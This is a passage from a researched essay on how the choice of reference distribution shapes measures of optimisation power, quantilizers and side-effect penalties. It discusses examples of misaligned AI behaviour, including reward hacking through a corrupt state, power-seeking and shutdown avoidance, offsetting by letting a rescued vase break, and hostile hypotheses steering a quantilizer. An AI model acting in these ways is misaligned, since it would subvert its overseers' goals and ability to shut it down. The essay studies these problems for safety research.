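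They also ran the agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0) and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9. Almost every other tile was worth 0.1, so high rewards were much rarer than the theorem requires. With four goal tiles, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward of between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, while a standard learning algorithm got stuck on the corrupt tile and averaged 0.01. A uniform choice among the five high-reward tiles would average 0.72, so the result fits the theory. With one goal tile, a uniform choice would average 0.45, but the agent averaged 0.38 at a threshold of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.8 it averaged only 0.05, so it evidently ended up on the corrupt tile much more than half the time.

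The proof of the guarantee works for any reference that gives the corrupt states a small total probability and makes high rewards similarly common, even if its probabilities are unequal. A uniform reference meets these conditions only if the corrupt states are a small share of the list.

### What counts as one possibility

The list of possibilities depends on how finely someone describes the world. Under a uniform reference over three outcomes, the gambler from the earlier example beat the steady agent by 0.79 bits to 0.58. Suppose a more detailed description splits the worst outcome into fourteen versions that differ only in the weather, which neither agent cares about. Counting the resulting sixteen possibilities equally gives the worst outcome a total probability of 7/8 and the other two 1/16 each. This is the reference under which the steady agent won by 3 bits to 2.

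Splitting plans into versions and counting each version equally can produce any reference whose probabilities are fractions. For example, the human reference is uniform over a list with 400 versions of plan A, 350 of B, 200 of C, 49 of D and one of E. Counting all possibilities equally therefore doesn't determine a reference until someone has fixed the list, and anyone free to choose the list can get almost any scores they like.

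Adding outcomes that can never happen also changes the scores. The table shows the scores of plans D and E under a uniform reference when the list of five plans changes but the plans themselves do not.

| List | Bits for D | Bits for E |
|---|---|---|
| The original five plans | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Plan A split into five versions | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Plan E split into five versions | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Five impossible plans added, all worse than A | 2.3 | 3.3 |
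| Five impossible plans added, all better than E | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Including impossible bad plans does limited harm, because it adds one bit to the score of every real plan and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Including impossible good plans shrinks the gap between D and E from 1 bit to 0.2. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave the example of finding a short program that reproduces the human genome. The task is probably no harder when the candidates include all programs up to ten gigabytes rather than up to one gigabyte, but the longer list adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

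MEG has the same weakness with actions. If a finer description splits the mouse's move away from the cheese into walking, running and crawling away, all equally likely under random choice, the mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.67. If the description splits the move toward the cheese instead, the score falls to 0.007, because random choice now leads to the cheese three times in four. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the choice of variables and how finely they are divided. In the extreme case, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so they consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

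*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, partly because tests of behaviour amount to looking for objectives that nobody has specified. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. The mouse example supports the narrower conclusion that nothing in the mouse's behaviour determines the right list of actions. Anyone can still check the score once the goal and the list are fixed.

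Everitt and colleagues' guarantee also depends on how the world is described. In a world of 1,000 states, one corrupt state gives a regret bound of 0.06. If that state is being in the shower, and the description distinguishes 100 water temperatures, there are 100 corrupt states out of 1,099 and the bound rises to 0.51, even if the other assumptions still hold. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a sound state and all the others lead to a single corrupt state. With 100 actions, choosing an action uniformly leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while choosing a state uniformly does so half the time.

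Sampling uniformly from high-scoring policies can fail for a similar reason. If there are many routes into and out of a single corrupt state, most high-scoring policies may get their reward there, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. Everitt and colleagues therefore construct a second agent, which samples from policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. They call it impractical because it has to evaluate every policy first.

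### Alternating bits and pleasant songs

Even when everyone agrees on the list of possibilities, a count may not measure what people mean by difficulty. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks, each of which requires an output of ten million bits. The first requires bits that alternate. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second requires a music file that plays a pleasant song. Many more strings qualify, so the score is lower, even though composing a pleasant song takes far more work than writing the few lines of code that can produce an alternating string.

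Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because the reader sees at once a short program that solves it. Someone who guessed strings at random, and learned only whether each guess was right, would find the alternating string harder. Another mind might compose songs easily and struggle with the alternating pattern. As with the two climbers, Yudkowsky treats the difficulty of a search as separate from optimisation, and adds that a good account of impressiveness would have to build on the simpler measure.

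The reply is fair, but it shows that the uniform score measures only how hard a result is to find by blind guessing, which hardly any capable agent uses. A result with probability p takes 1/p random guesses on average, so the score is the logarithm of the expected number of guesses. One proposed repair gives more probability to strings that short programs can produce, which would sharply lower the score of the alternating string.

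A third reader described an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin should not land heads. Half of the listed outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can score about 1 bit at most. This limit holds even if it vaporises the coin and builds a power station around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone, because the count ignores everything else the AI does to the world. A safety researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from the score about how dangerous the AI was.

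### Why larger sets of options tend to win

A uniform reference gives every outcome the same weight, so a large group of outcomes gets more weight than a small one. This matters because an agent that keeps its power usually has more outcomes open to it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with Pac-Man. A ghost kills Pac-Man if it goes left, but if it goes right it can end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so a maximiser stays alive in the other four.

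Their theorem generalises this count. Suppose relabelling outcomes can swap a small set of options, A, with any of n separate parts of a larger set, B, without changing the full set of options. Take any utility function and consider every way of shuffling its values among the outcomes. The shuffles that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that maximise or minimise utility, for best-of-n with uniform draws, and for quantilizers with a uniform reference. These procedures depend only on the options' expected utilities, so if two options swap utilities, they also swap their chances of selection. A quantilizer has this property when its reference gives every option the same probability.

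Making the quantilizer milder does not remove the tendency to survive. With q = 1/2, it chooses the top-ranked outcome with probability 2/3 and the second-ranked with probability 1/3. Pac-Man is then more likely to die than to survive only when death ranks first, which again happens in two of the six assignments. With q above 2/3, even a top-ranked death has a probability below 1/2, so Pac-Man is more likely to survive under all six. This is because a larger q brings the agent closer to the uniform reference, which gives survival a probability of 2/3. Survival is harmless in Pac-Man, but the same argument applies to an AI system that can reach more outcomes by avoiding shutdown.

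The theorem depends on the list as much as the scores do. Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player has five actions at the start. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If goals assign values to the actions themselves, most shuffles make one of the other four actions best, and the player dies. If goals assign values to the later outcomes, most shuffles make climbing down the ladder best, because a living player can reach many more outcomes than a dead one.

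The word "most" also implies a second uniform count, over goals. Designers do not pick a goal by shuffling utilities at random. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the claim may have limited predictive value. Without knowing something about an agent's goals, one cannot always say which of two options gives it more power. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute power.

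Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the quantilizer result also holds for non-uniform references, provided every option in the larger set is at least as probable under the reference as every option in the smaller one. This is easy to check for Pac-Man when no two outcomes have the same utility. If a fruit ranks above death, the quantilizer assigns probability to the fruit first, and gives it at least as much as death can get. Death can therefore be the more likely result only when it ranks first.

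A reference that makes the power-keeping options improbable does not meet this condition, and the tendency can disappear. Suppose a reference gives accepting shutdown a probability of 0.9 and two ways of staying on 0.05 each. With q = 0.25, the quantilizer stays on with a probability of at most 0.10/0.25 = 40%, however it ranks the three outcomes. With q = 0.05, it always takes its top-ranked outcome, so it stays on under four of the six possible rankings.

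## The view that simpler possibilities should count for more

Counting all possibilities equally makes every score depend on how someone has listed them. A simplicity-weighted reference tries to avoid this by giving more probability to possibilities with short descriptions. Here, a description is a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits.

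### The universal prior

Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of getting a particular L-bit program is 2^(−L), or 1 in 1,024 for ten bits and about 1 in a million for twenty. No valid program may be the beginning of another, so the probabilities of all valid programs add up to at most 1. The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, gives each result the probability that a random program produces it. For a result x, this is 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x.

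*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that counting programs equally gives the same weights. Each string of l bits is treated as a program. If a program needs only its first L bits, the remaining l − L bits can be anything, so 2^(l−L) of the 2^l strings do the same thing, a share of 2^(−L). The universal prior is therefore a uniform reference over programs rather than over their outputs.

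This reverses the earlier comparison between the alternating string and the pleasant song. The string's score falls from nearly ten million bits to at most 200 if a 200-bit program can print it. A pleasant song scores at most the length of the shortest program that writes one, which is probably more than 200 bits, so the song now counts as the harder task.

The universal prior also works for infinite lists of possibilities. No distribution can give every whole number the same positive probability, but the universal prior gives the number n at least 1/(n(log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor. Regrouping the possibilities also changes the prior little. If a finer description splits an outcome into versions that differ only in the weather, each version needs extra bits to specify its weather and so gets less weight. Hutter proves that the versions' total weight equals the original outcome's weight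 up to a constant factor, provided a short program can do the regrouping.

That constant matters for small problems. Hutter regards a constant of 100 as reasonable, but in the five-plan example no score exceeds 10 bits. The protection against regrouping is useful only when scores differ by much more than the constant.

A further argument for the universal prior is that it never gives much more credit than another reference would. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states the theorem behind this. For any reference ρ that a program can compute, the universal prior gives each result at least 2^(−K(ρ)) times the probability that ρ gives it. Taking logarithms,

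score under the universal prior ≤ score under ρ + K(ρ).

The bound is tight when ρ is simple but almost uninformative when ρ is human behaviour, because a program that reproduces human choices would be enormous. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that this property explains why the prior predicts well, and doubts that a preference for simplicity adds anything to the explanation.

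### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, uses description length to measure how intelligently a policy pursues a goal. For a given goal and a given set of beliefs about the environment, one finds the shortest policy that achieves at least as much expected utility as the agent's policy. Two penalties then come off its length:

g = length of that shortest policy − length of the goal − divergence of the beliefs from the universal prior.

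The agent's score is the highest g over all goals and beliefs. The penalties stop a policy from scoring well merely by achieving the goal of doing exactly what it does. Describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so g for that goal is near zero.

Once the goal and the beliefs are fixed, the penalties are constants, and Kosoy notes that g is then essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies instead of outcomes. The reference distribution gives each policy a weight of 2^(−K). The policies that do at least as well as the agent's together weigh at least as much as the shortest of them, so the rank measure cannot exceed that policy's length. The measure could be much smaller only if very many longer policies also did at least as well as the agent's, which seldom happens, for the reason given in the discussion of quantilizers below.

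A measure based only on description length gives exhaustive search a low score, because "find the best policy for this goal and these beliefs" is hardly longer than the goal and the beliefs themselves. Perfect play at chess might therefore score almost nothing. Kosoy's first version also counts memory and the logarithm of computing time, both for running the policy and for producing it. Kosoy later concluded that the version without these additions is workable too, because no program can compute the universal prior, so none can carry out the search when the agent's beliefs are that prior.

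### A quantilizer as an optimiser with few bits

One critic of quantilizers has argued that a quantilizer that takes the top 2^(−n) fraction of a simplicity-weighted reference distribution performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only n bits.

For the first, let s be the best plan that n bits can describe. Its reference probability is at least 2^(−n), so the plans at least as good as s have a total probability of at least 2^(−n). The quantilizer samples only from the top 2^(−n) of the reference distribution, ranked by how good the plans are, so it never picks a plan worse than s.

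The second half uses a fixed program that generates a long pseudo-random series of plans from the reference distribution. On average, one plan in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction. The chance that none of the first 10 × 2ⁿ plans does is about e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. So some suitable plan almost certainly has a position in the series that takes at most n + 4 bits to write down. The optimiser can output "carry out plan number m", which takes those bits plus a constant number for the instruction and the generator. It therefore does at least as well as a typical draw from the quantilizer. If most of the quantilizer's average utility comes from a plan it has a 2% chance of choosing, the optimiser needs about six more bits to pick out that plan.

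The argument assumes that plans can include running a program, or that the world contains something like a computer on which the agent can run one. Writing m so that the machine can tell where it ends may add about 2 log₂ n bits, unless the length is known in advance. The argument also assumes that the generator has no special relation to the goal. That assumption fails if, for example, the goal is to output any million-bit string that no program shorter than 999,999 bits can print. More than half of all million-bit strings qualify, and a short program can copy out a million coin tosses. If that program has 40 bits, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−41) always succeeds, while an optimiser limited to a few hundred bits always fails. Few practical goals reward incompressibility.

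The critic concludes that quantilizers are a failure, since MIRI had already considered restricting an AI's output and was not satisfied with it. That conclusion is largely right for this reference distribution, because short plans aren't necessarily safe. If the plan with the highest proxy utility is harmful and has a 15-bit description, a quantilizer with q = 2^(−20) always chooses it or something that scores equally well. With unlimited computing power, "search for the plan with the highest proxy utility and carry it out" is also a plan. Once n exceeds the length of that instruction, the quantilizer does as well on the proxy as a full maximiser.

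The first half of the proof fails for a human reference, because people choose some n-bit plans with a probability below 2^(−n). Suppose plan E from the five-plan example has a three-bit description. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 always picks E under the simplicity-weighted reference, but under the human reference it picks E with a probability of 0.001/0.125 = 0.8%. The second half of the proof still holds if the optimiser's allowance also covers a program that imitates human choices. So a human-based quantilizer is no stronger than an optimiser with that larger allowance, and it may be far weaker than one with n bits. The critic's conclusion does not apply to MIRI's own example of a reference, which was human behaviour.

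### The choice of machine

Program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. If one universal machine can imitate another with a translation program of c bits, descriptions on the first are at most c bits longer than on the second. This is the invariance theorem, which defenders of the universal prior cite as evidence of its objectivity. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that if c covers translation in both directions, changing the machine multiplies a probability by at most 4^c. A score therefore moves by at most 2c bits.

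The guarantee holds for two machines fixed in advance. Sterkenburg points out that if someone fixes the object first and then chooses the machines, its complexity on them can differ by any amount. The same freedom applies to the rank measure, because mixing any computable distribution with a universal prior gives another universal prior. So one can put 99.999% of the weight on the human reference and the rest on an ordinary universal prior, and the five plans will score almost exactly as they did under the human reference. A change of machine can therefore cause any reversal on a finite list that a change of reference can.

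Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage this can do to an intelligence measure. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the measure in *Universal Intelligence* because they wanted an absolute scale. IQ compares a person with a group of people, and they thought such a comparison would be a poor guide to machines that might differ in intelligence by many orders of magnitude. Their measure averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighting each by 2^(−K), so simplicity applies to the environments and not to results or policies. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined and no computer can run, gets the highest possible score.

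Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. The prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. It gives the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2. Both make the same predictions while the agent follows the policy, so no observation can lower the agent's belief in the punishment. Departing from the policy has an expected reward below ε, so an AIXI with this prior keeps doing nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than ε.

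So any computable policy comes within any chosen margin of the top score on some machine. An AIXI built for one machine can score almost zero on another where the maximum is almost 1. A small translation program does not prevent this, since for ε = 0.001 the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run programs written for the original one.

A predictor with a badly chosen machine makes only a limited number of extra errors before it learns from the data, but an agent gets no data about actions it never tries. Leike and Hutter discuss adding deliberate exploration, which can make an agent's long-run average performance independent of the machine, but the agent must then take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Exploration also doesn't make the intelligence measure any less arbitrary.

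Kosoy's measure is less vulnerable to the dogmatic prior because it penalises beliefs that single out one policy for protection. Kosoy claims that changing the machine shifts g by only a constant. If so, very large differences in g between agents are meaningful, but a difference of a few bits could still depend on the machine.

Another reply is to agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. People could still write programs in their favourite language if they supplied an interpreter for the agreed machine. Agreement would make scores comparable, but a different choice of machine might rank the agents differently. Attempts to find a naturally correct machine have failed so far. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to find a stable distribution over machines,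 based on how easily each can emulate the others, which found that none exists. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds that any class of natural machines would have to exclude those that assign arbitrary weights.

The problem already affects practical tests. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) scores language models against predictions from short programs on one simple machine. The results were stable when the programs' maximum length and weighting changed. The paper did not test a second machine, but it warns that a different universal machine could change the scores and most of the rankings, especially when descriptions are only tens of bits long.

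In a 2025 post on defining intelligence, Jessica Taylor objects to Legg and Hutter's measure for a different reason, which is that it fixes the goal as reward. Taylor thinks it absurd to call a machine that makes paperclips unintelligent because it produces few staples. To avoid fixing a goal, Taylor calls an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as harnessing energy. Taylor specifies no baseline for this. "Tends to" implies a range of environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, but Taylor gives them no weights, and remarks that even a maximum-entropy distribution depends on how one describes the possibilities. The definition therefore does not yet give a number of bits.

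### Hypotheses with aims of their own

The universal prior gives shorter programs more weight and ignores how long they run, so a very short program can have a lot of weight even if it simulates a whole universe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that this could let beings in such a universe influence anyone who relies on the prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument in steps. Simple physical laws can produce intelligent life. Some of those beings work out that their universe has a short program and that people elsewhere may use the universal prior to make decisions. They control the part of their world that the program outputs, and make it match the data those people see. The program gains weight because it predicts well, and the beings then distort a prediction that matters to them.

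The post estimates that a program for such a universe might take between 10 and 1,000 bytes. An important decision would draw on at least a million bytes of observations, so the program could be tiny compared with any honest explanation of the data. One objection is that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that only predicts well. The reply is that the program doesn't need to include instructions for the switch, because the simulated beings decide to make it themselves.

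*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* raises a harder objection. The beings can study their own physics, but they cannot see which features of their world the program outputs. Even a small Turing machine with ten states could have 3^80 output rules, and intelligence does not help in guessing among equally likely rules. Christiano replied that ordinary explanations face a similar difficulty, because a program that simulates our universe also needs a complicated rule to pick out one camera on Earth. He added that the beings could send their signal through many channels at once, and need only make it easier to pick out than the camera. The exchange did not settle how likely any of this is, which depends on guesses about civilisations that nobody can observe.

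Penalising computing time would weaken the argument less than one might expect, because if each doubling of running time adds one bit to the penalty, a simulation of 10^120 steps is penalised by only about 400 bits, or 50 bytes. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* argues that Christiano's argument depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace it. If so, choosing a different reference distribution may not remove the danger.

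Even a small share of corrupted weight could determine what a quantilizer selects. Suppose an AI uses the universal prior to predict which plans a trustworthy adviser would suggest, and uses those predictions as its reference distribution. If hostile hypotheses supply 0.1% of the reference, and all their plans have higher proxy utility than the honest ones, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 always selects a hostile plan. With q = 0.1, it selects a hostile plan 1% of the time.

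## The view that the reference is what would happen without the agent

Uniform and simplicity-weighted references both leave out what was going to happen anyway. Someone who turns $1,000 into $1 million has surely achieved more than someone who started with $1 million and left it alone, but if the outcome is final wealth, both references give the two people the same score. If optimisation is the difference an agent makes, the reference should give each outcome the probability it would have if the agent did not act.

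### The room-tidying robot

A robot tries to tidy a room, which ends up either tidy (the better outcome) or untidy. If the room would be tidy with probability 1/2,048 without the robot, a tidy room scores −log₂(1/2,048) = 11 bits. An untidy room scores 0, so a robot that succeeds 90% of the time averages 9.9 bits.

The score depends on the room as much as on the robot. The table shows the same robot's score in four places, assuming it always succeeds.

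| Where the robot works | Chance of a tidy room without it | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A nursery full of toys | 1/1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| A student's bedroom | 1/2,048 | 11.0 |
| An office with a cleaner on half the days | 1/2 | 1.0 |
| A hotel with a reliable cleaner | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A defender of this reference can accept these numbers, because the robot makes little difference in the hotel. But the score then measures the robot's contribution in one place rather than its ability. Measuring ability would require averaging over many rooms and deciding how much weight to give each one.

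Agents' individual contributions also need not add up to their joint contribution. If two robots share the student's bedroom and each would tidy it 99% of the time on its own, removing one changes almost nothing, so each scores about 0.01 bits. The pair scores 11 bits when both are removed.

*Measuring Optimization Power* describes the reference as what would happen without any optimisation, which can differ from what would happen without one particular agent. In the office, if only the robot is removed, the cleaner remains and the robot scores 1 bit. If every optimiser is removed, the cleaner goes too, and the robot might score 11 bits.

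### Forgetting the agent

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Meaning and Agency* (2023) that this kind of reference is artificial. Demski borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict the turns but is confident that they will arrive. To score the friend, we imagine the car turning at random at each junction instead. If there are ten junctions with three choices at each, and only one route reaches the airport, the random car has a 1 in 59,049 chance of arriving, so the friend scores 15.8 bits.

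However, Yudkowsky doesn't believe the car will turn at random. He expects to arrive whichever turns his friend takes, because he thinks the friend knows the way. If his actual probability of arriving is 99%, the score is 0.01 bits. To get 15.8 bits, he has to forget that his friend is a competent driver while remembering the roads, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to pick out what to forget. We could then use the measure to check whether something already identified as an agent is optimising, but not to find agents in the first place.

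Even with the agent identified, there are several ways to remove it. If the car would have stayed parked without the friend, arriving would have been almost impossible, so the friend scores many bits. If Yudkowsky would instead have taken a taxi and arrived 95% of the time, the friend scores only 0.07 bits.

Removing the wrong thing produces absurd scores. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, points out that some definitions of optimisation would count a bottle cap as an optimiser because it keeps water in a bottle. Suppose each water molecule would have an independent even chance of being outside the bottle without the cap. The cap then scores one bit per molecule, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ bits for half a litre. Filan also asks about the liver of someone who works to make money. The person would earn nothing without a liver, so the liver would score as if it had produced the whole income.

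Altair replied to Demski that people selectively forget agents all the time, for instance when they judge a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the same situation. Demski agreed that this operation is often clear, but doubted that it can be defined mathematically in a satisfying way without already having a way to detect agents.

Altair's draft post *The optimization toolbox* suggests an experiment for locating an optimiser. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a pattern called a glider gun keeps producing small moving shapes. One can flip each cell in turn, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the shapes. If flipping a cell ruins production, the cell probably belongs to the optimiser. But flipping a cell in an empty region might create a pattern that drifts over and destroys the gun, and Altair would not call that region part of the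 optimiser. The test would also pick out a person's liver, since damaging it stops their income. It finds the parts that a result depends on, which is less than Demski asks for.

The same draft offers a reference that doesn't require finding the agent or removing it from the system. The reference is the average distance the system moves up the preference ordering across runs from many starting conditions, and a particular run's score is its distance from that average. Someone must still choose the starting conditions and their weights, so the problems of equal counting return.

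Demski's own proposal relies on an observer's honest beliefs. Alice sees Bob as an agent with a certain goal if, on learning Bob's choice, she would make the same choice in pursuit of that goal. This test gives a yes or no answer, but Demski hoped to rank agents by whose choice Alice would follow after hearing two of them. A reader found a counterexample in which agents guess a hidden coin toss. Bob is wrong a quarter of the time, Carol is wrong 1% of the time, and Dan reveals only whether Carol is wrong. Alice follows Carol over Bob and Bob over Dan, but after hearing both Carol and Dan, she overrides Carol when Dan reveals that Carol is wrong. The proposal therefore does not yet give a consistent ranking, let alone a number of bits.

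### What the observer knows

Another objection is that the world without the agent never happens, so its probabilities are only somebody's beliefs. One observer of the office knows that the cleaner is on holiday and gives a tidy room a probability of 1/2,048 without the robot. Another knows only that the cleaner works half the days and gives it 1/2. When the robot tidies the room, the first observer reports 11 bits of optimisation and the second reports 1 bit. Some critics add that a fully informed observer would know that the robot was going to tidy the room, and so would have no alternative to compare it with.

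The formula works even for a fully informed observer, because it uses the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot. Certainty about what the robot will do doesn't change that probability. The more confident the observer is that the room would have stayed untidy, the higher the score.

On this view, the two observers who disagree can run a controlled experiment. They set up the untidy room and record what happens with the robot, then set it up again and record what happens without it. Anyone can repeat this, so the reference no longer depends on private beliefs.

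Establishing a high score takes many runs, though. If 100 runs without the robot never produce a tidy room, they support a score of at least 5 bits with 95% confidence. Supporting 11 bits takes about 6,100 such runs, and each further bit doubles the number. The experimenter must also decide what may vary between runs. If the set-ups were identical and the world were deterministic, every run without the robot would end the same way, and a tidy room would score either zero or infinity. An intermediate score depends on variation that the experimenter has allowed, such as whether the cleaner might be on holiday.

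Simulations make the comparison easier. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of test environments for side effects, runs a copy of the initial state forward without the agent acting. Because small changes can grow quickly in these environments, it samples many runs and compares the distribution of their results with the distribution when the agent acts.

### Three versions of doing nothing

The world without the agent is harder to use as a limit. A quantilizer needs probabilities for actions, and here the reference action is to do nothing. If that action has probability 1, a quantilizer does nothing for every value of q. Researchers who want a useful agent that disturbs little else have instead subtracted a penalty from its reward:

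total reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline,

where the baseline is a state of the world used for comparison and β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in small grid worlds. One of their measures of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline.

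The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without disturbing the sushi. If the person eats the sushi, that can't be undone, so it counts as a deviation from the starting state even though the agent did not cause it. An agent penalised using relative reachability with this baseline took the dish off the belt. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Both inaction baselines gave nearly perfect results.

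Using the starting state as the reference has the opposite problem, because an agent gets no credit for preventing change. A thermostat that keeps a house at 20 °C through a freezing night leaves the temperature unchanged. The starting state has probability 1 under this reference, so the thermostat scores 0 bits, while any improvement on the starting state, however slight, scores infinity.

**Inaction throughout.** This baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing since the start. It solves the sushi problem, since the person eats in that world too. Krakovna and colleagues then put a vase on the belt, where it would break if it reached the end, and rewarded the agent for taking it off. Under most of the penalties that applied to moving the vase, the agent took it off, collected the reward and put it back to break, which they call offsetting. Putting the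 vase back lowers the penalty because the vase also breaks in the baseline.

A rank measure gives no incentive to break the vase, because an intact vase ranks higher. But with this baseline, the comparison world moves further from the real one over time. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that undoing an old change can do severe harm, since other people may have made decisions that depend on it. Measurement has a similar problem. After ten years, the reference describes a world in which everyone has reacted to the agent's absence, and a score in bits includes all those reactions.

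"Doing nothing" can also mean either being present but inactive or never having been deployed. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) draw this distinction in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* because an agent's mere presence can affect the world. A security robot that frightens off burglars by standing still scores zero bits if the reference is its own inactivity, but may score many if the reference is a world where it was never deployed.

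The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the vase is safe in the comparison world too, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. All the stepwise penalties worked well in the vase test. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) prefers this baseline because it penalises each effect only once and never penalises inaction.

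This reference works poorly when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, which would crash if it did nothing. With this baseline, the car would receive no penalty for spilling a passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The same reference can also inflate the measure of how hard an agent optimises. If letting go of the wheel for one second leaves the car on the road half the time, each second of ordinary driving counts as 1 bit of optimisation, and an hour counts as 3,600. The total also depends on the time step. If the measure uses half-seconds instead, and the car stays on the road in 90% of them, the hour counts as about 1,100 bits.

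Adding up stepwise scores also rewards the robot for undoing its own damage. Suppose the robot throws a drawer's contents on the floor and then tidies them up. Making the mess scores 0, because the rank measure never goes negative. Tidying it scores 11 bits, because the mess would have stayed without the robot. The robot can repeat this all day, scoring 11 bits each time, though the room is never better than it was in the morning. If the reference is instead inaction throughout, the robot scores almost 0. A measure that can go negative, such as Garrabrant's, would subtract bits for making the mess.

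The two inaction baselines thus have opposite faults, and later work has not produced a satisfactory compromise. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that some offsetting is desirable. For example, an agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it, or the wind may knock over a vase inside. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead counts the broken vase when the agent opens the door, and closing the door does not remove that penalty. The paper proposes using inaction throughout as the reference and having the task reward specify which effects the designers want, such as an intact vase. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. Naiff and Goel suggest restarting the comparison after a fixed period, which permits closing the door but not undoing old changes. For a measure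 of optimisation, the length of that period would be another choice that affects the score.

### Flint's alternative

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, defines optimisation without comparing the world to one that lacks the agent. In *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system is a physical system that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even when something disturbs it on the way. One example is a computer that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program still reaches the same answer. Rolling billiard balls are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

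The definition applies to the whole system, so it doesn't require separating the agent from its surroundings. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. A tree qualifies because it regrows after losing a branch, although no part of it optimises the rest. The bottle cap does not qualify, because its target set is no smaller than its starting range and a molecule placed outside the bottle does not return.

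Flint's account also separates cases that look the same under the counterfactual reference. A ball in a smooth valley rolls to the bottom by itself, so a robot assigned to get it there makes no difference and scores 0 bits. Flint regards the valley with the robot as a stronger optimizing system than the valley alone, because a capable robot would lift the ball over any barrier that someone put in its way. He counts this ability to handle disturbances even if none occur. A safety researcher would similarly want to know what an AI system could do when obstructed.

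Demski agrees that this removes the need for an unnatural baseline without the agent, but some of the choices involved in a reference distribution remain. Calling the target set small requires comparing its size with the basin's, and Flint compares them by how many physical configurations each contains, which is close to equal counting. Comparing the robustness of two systems also requires deciding which disturbances matter. The robot helps with barriers, but flipping one bit in its memory could stop it working or make it carry the ball uphill, a weakness the ball alone doesn't have. Whether adding the robot makes the system more robust overall therefore depends on the relative weight given to barriers and memory errors.

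## The view that the reference should be human behaviour

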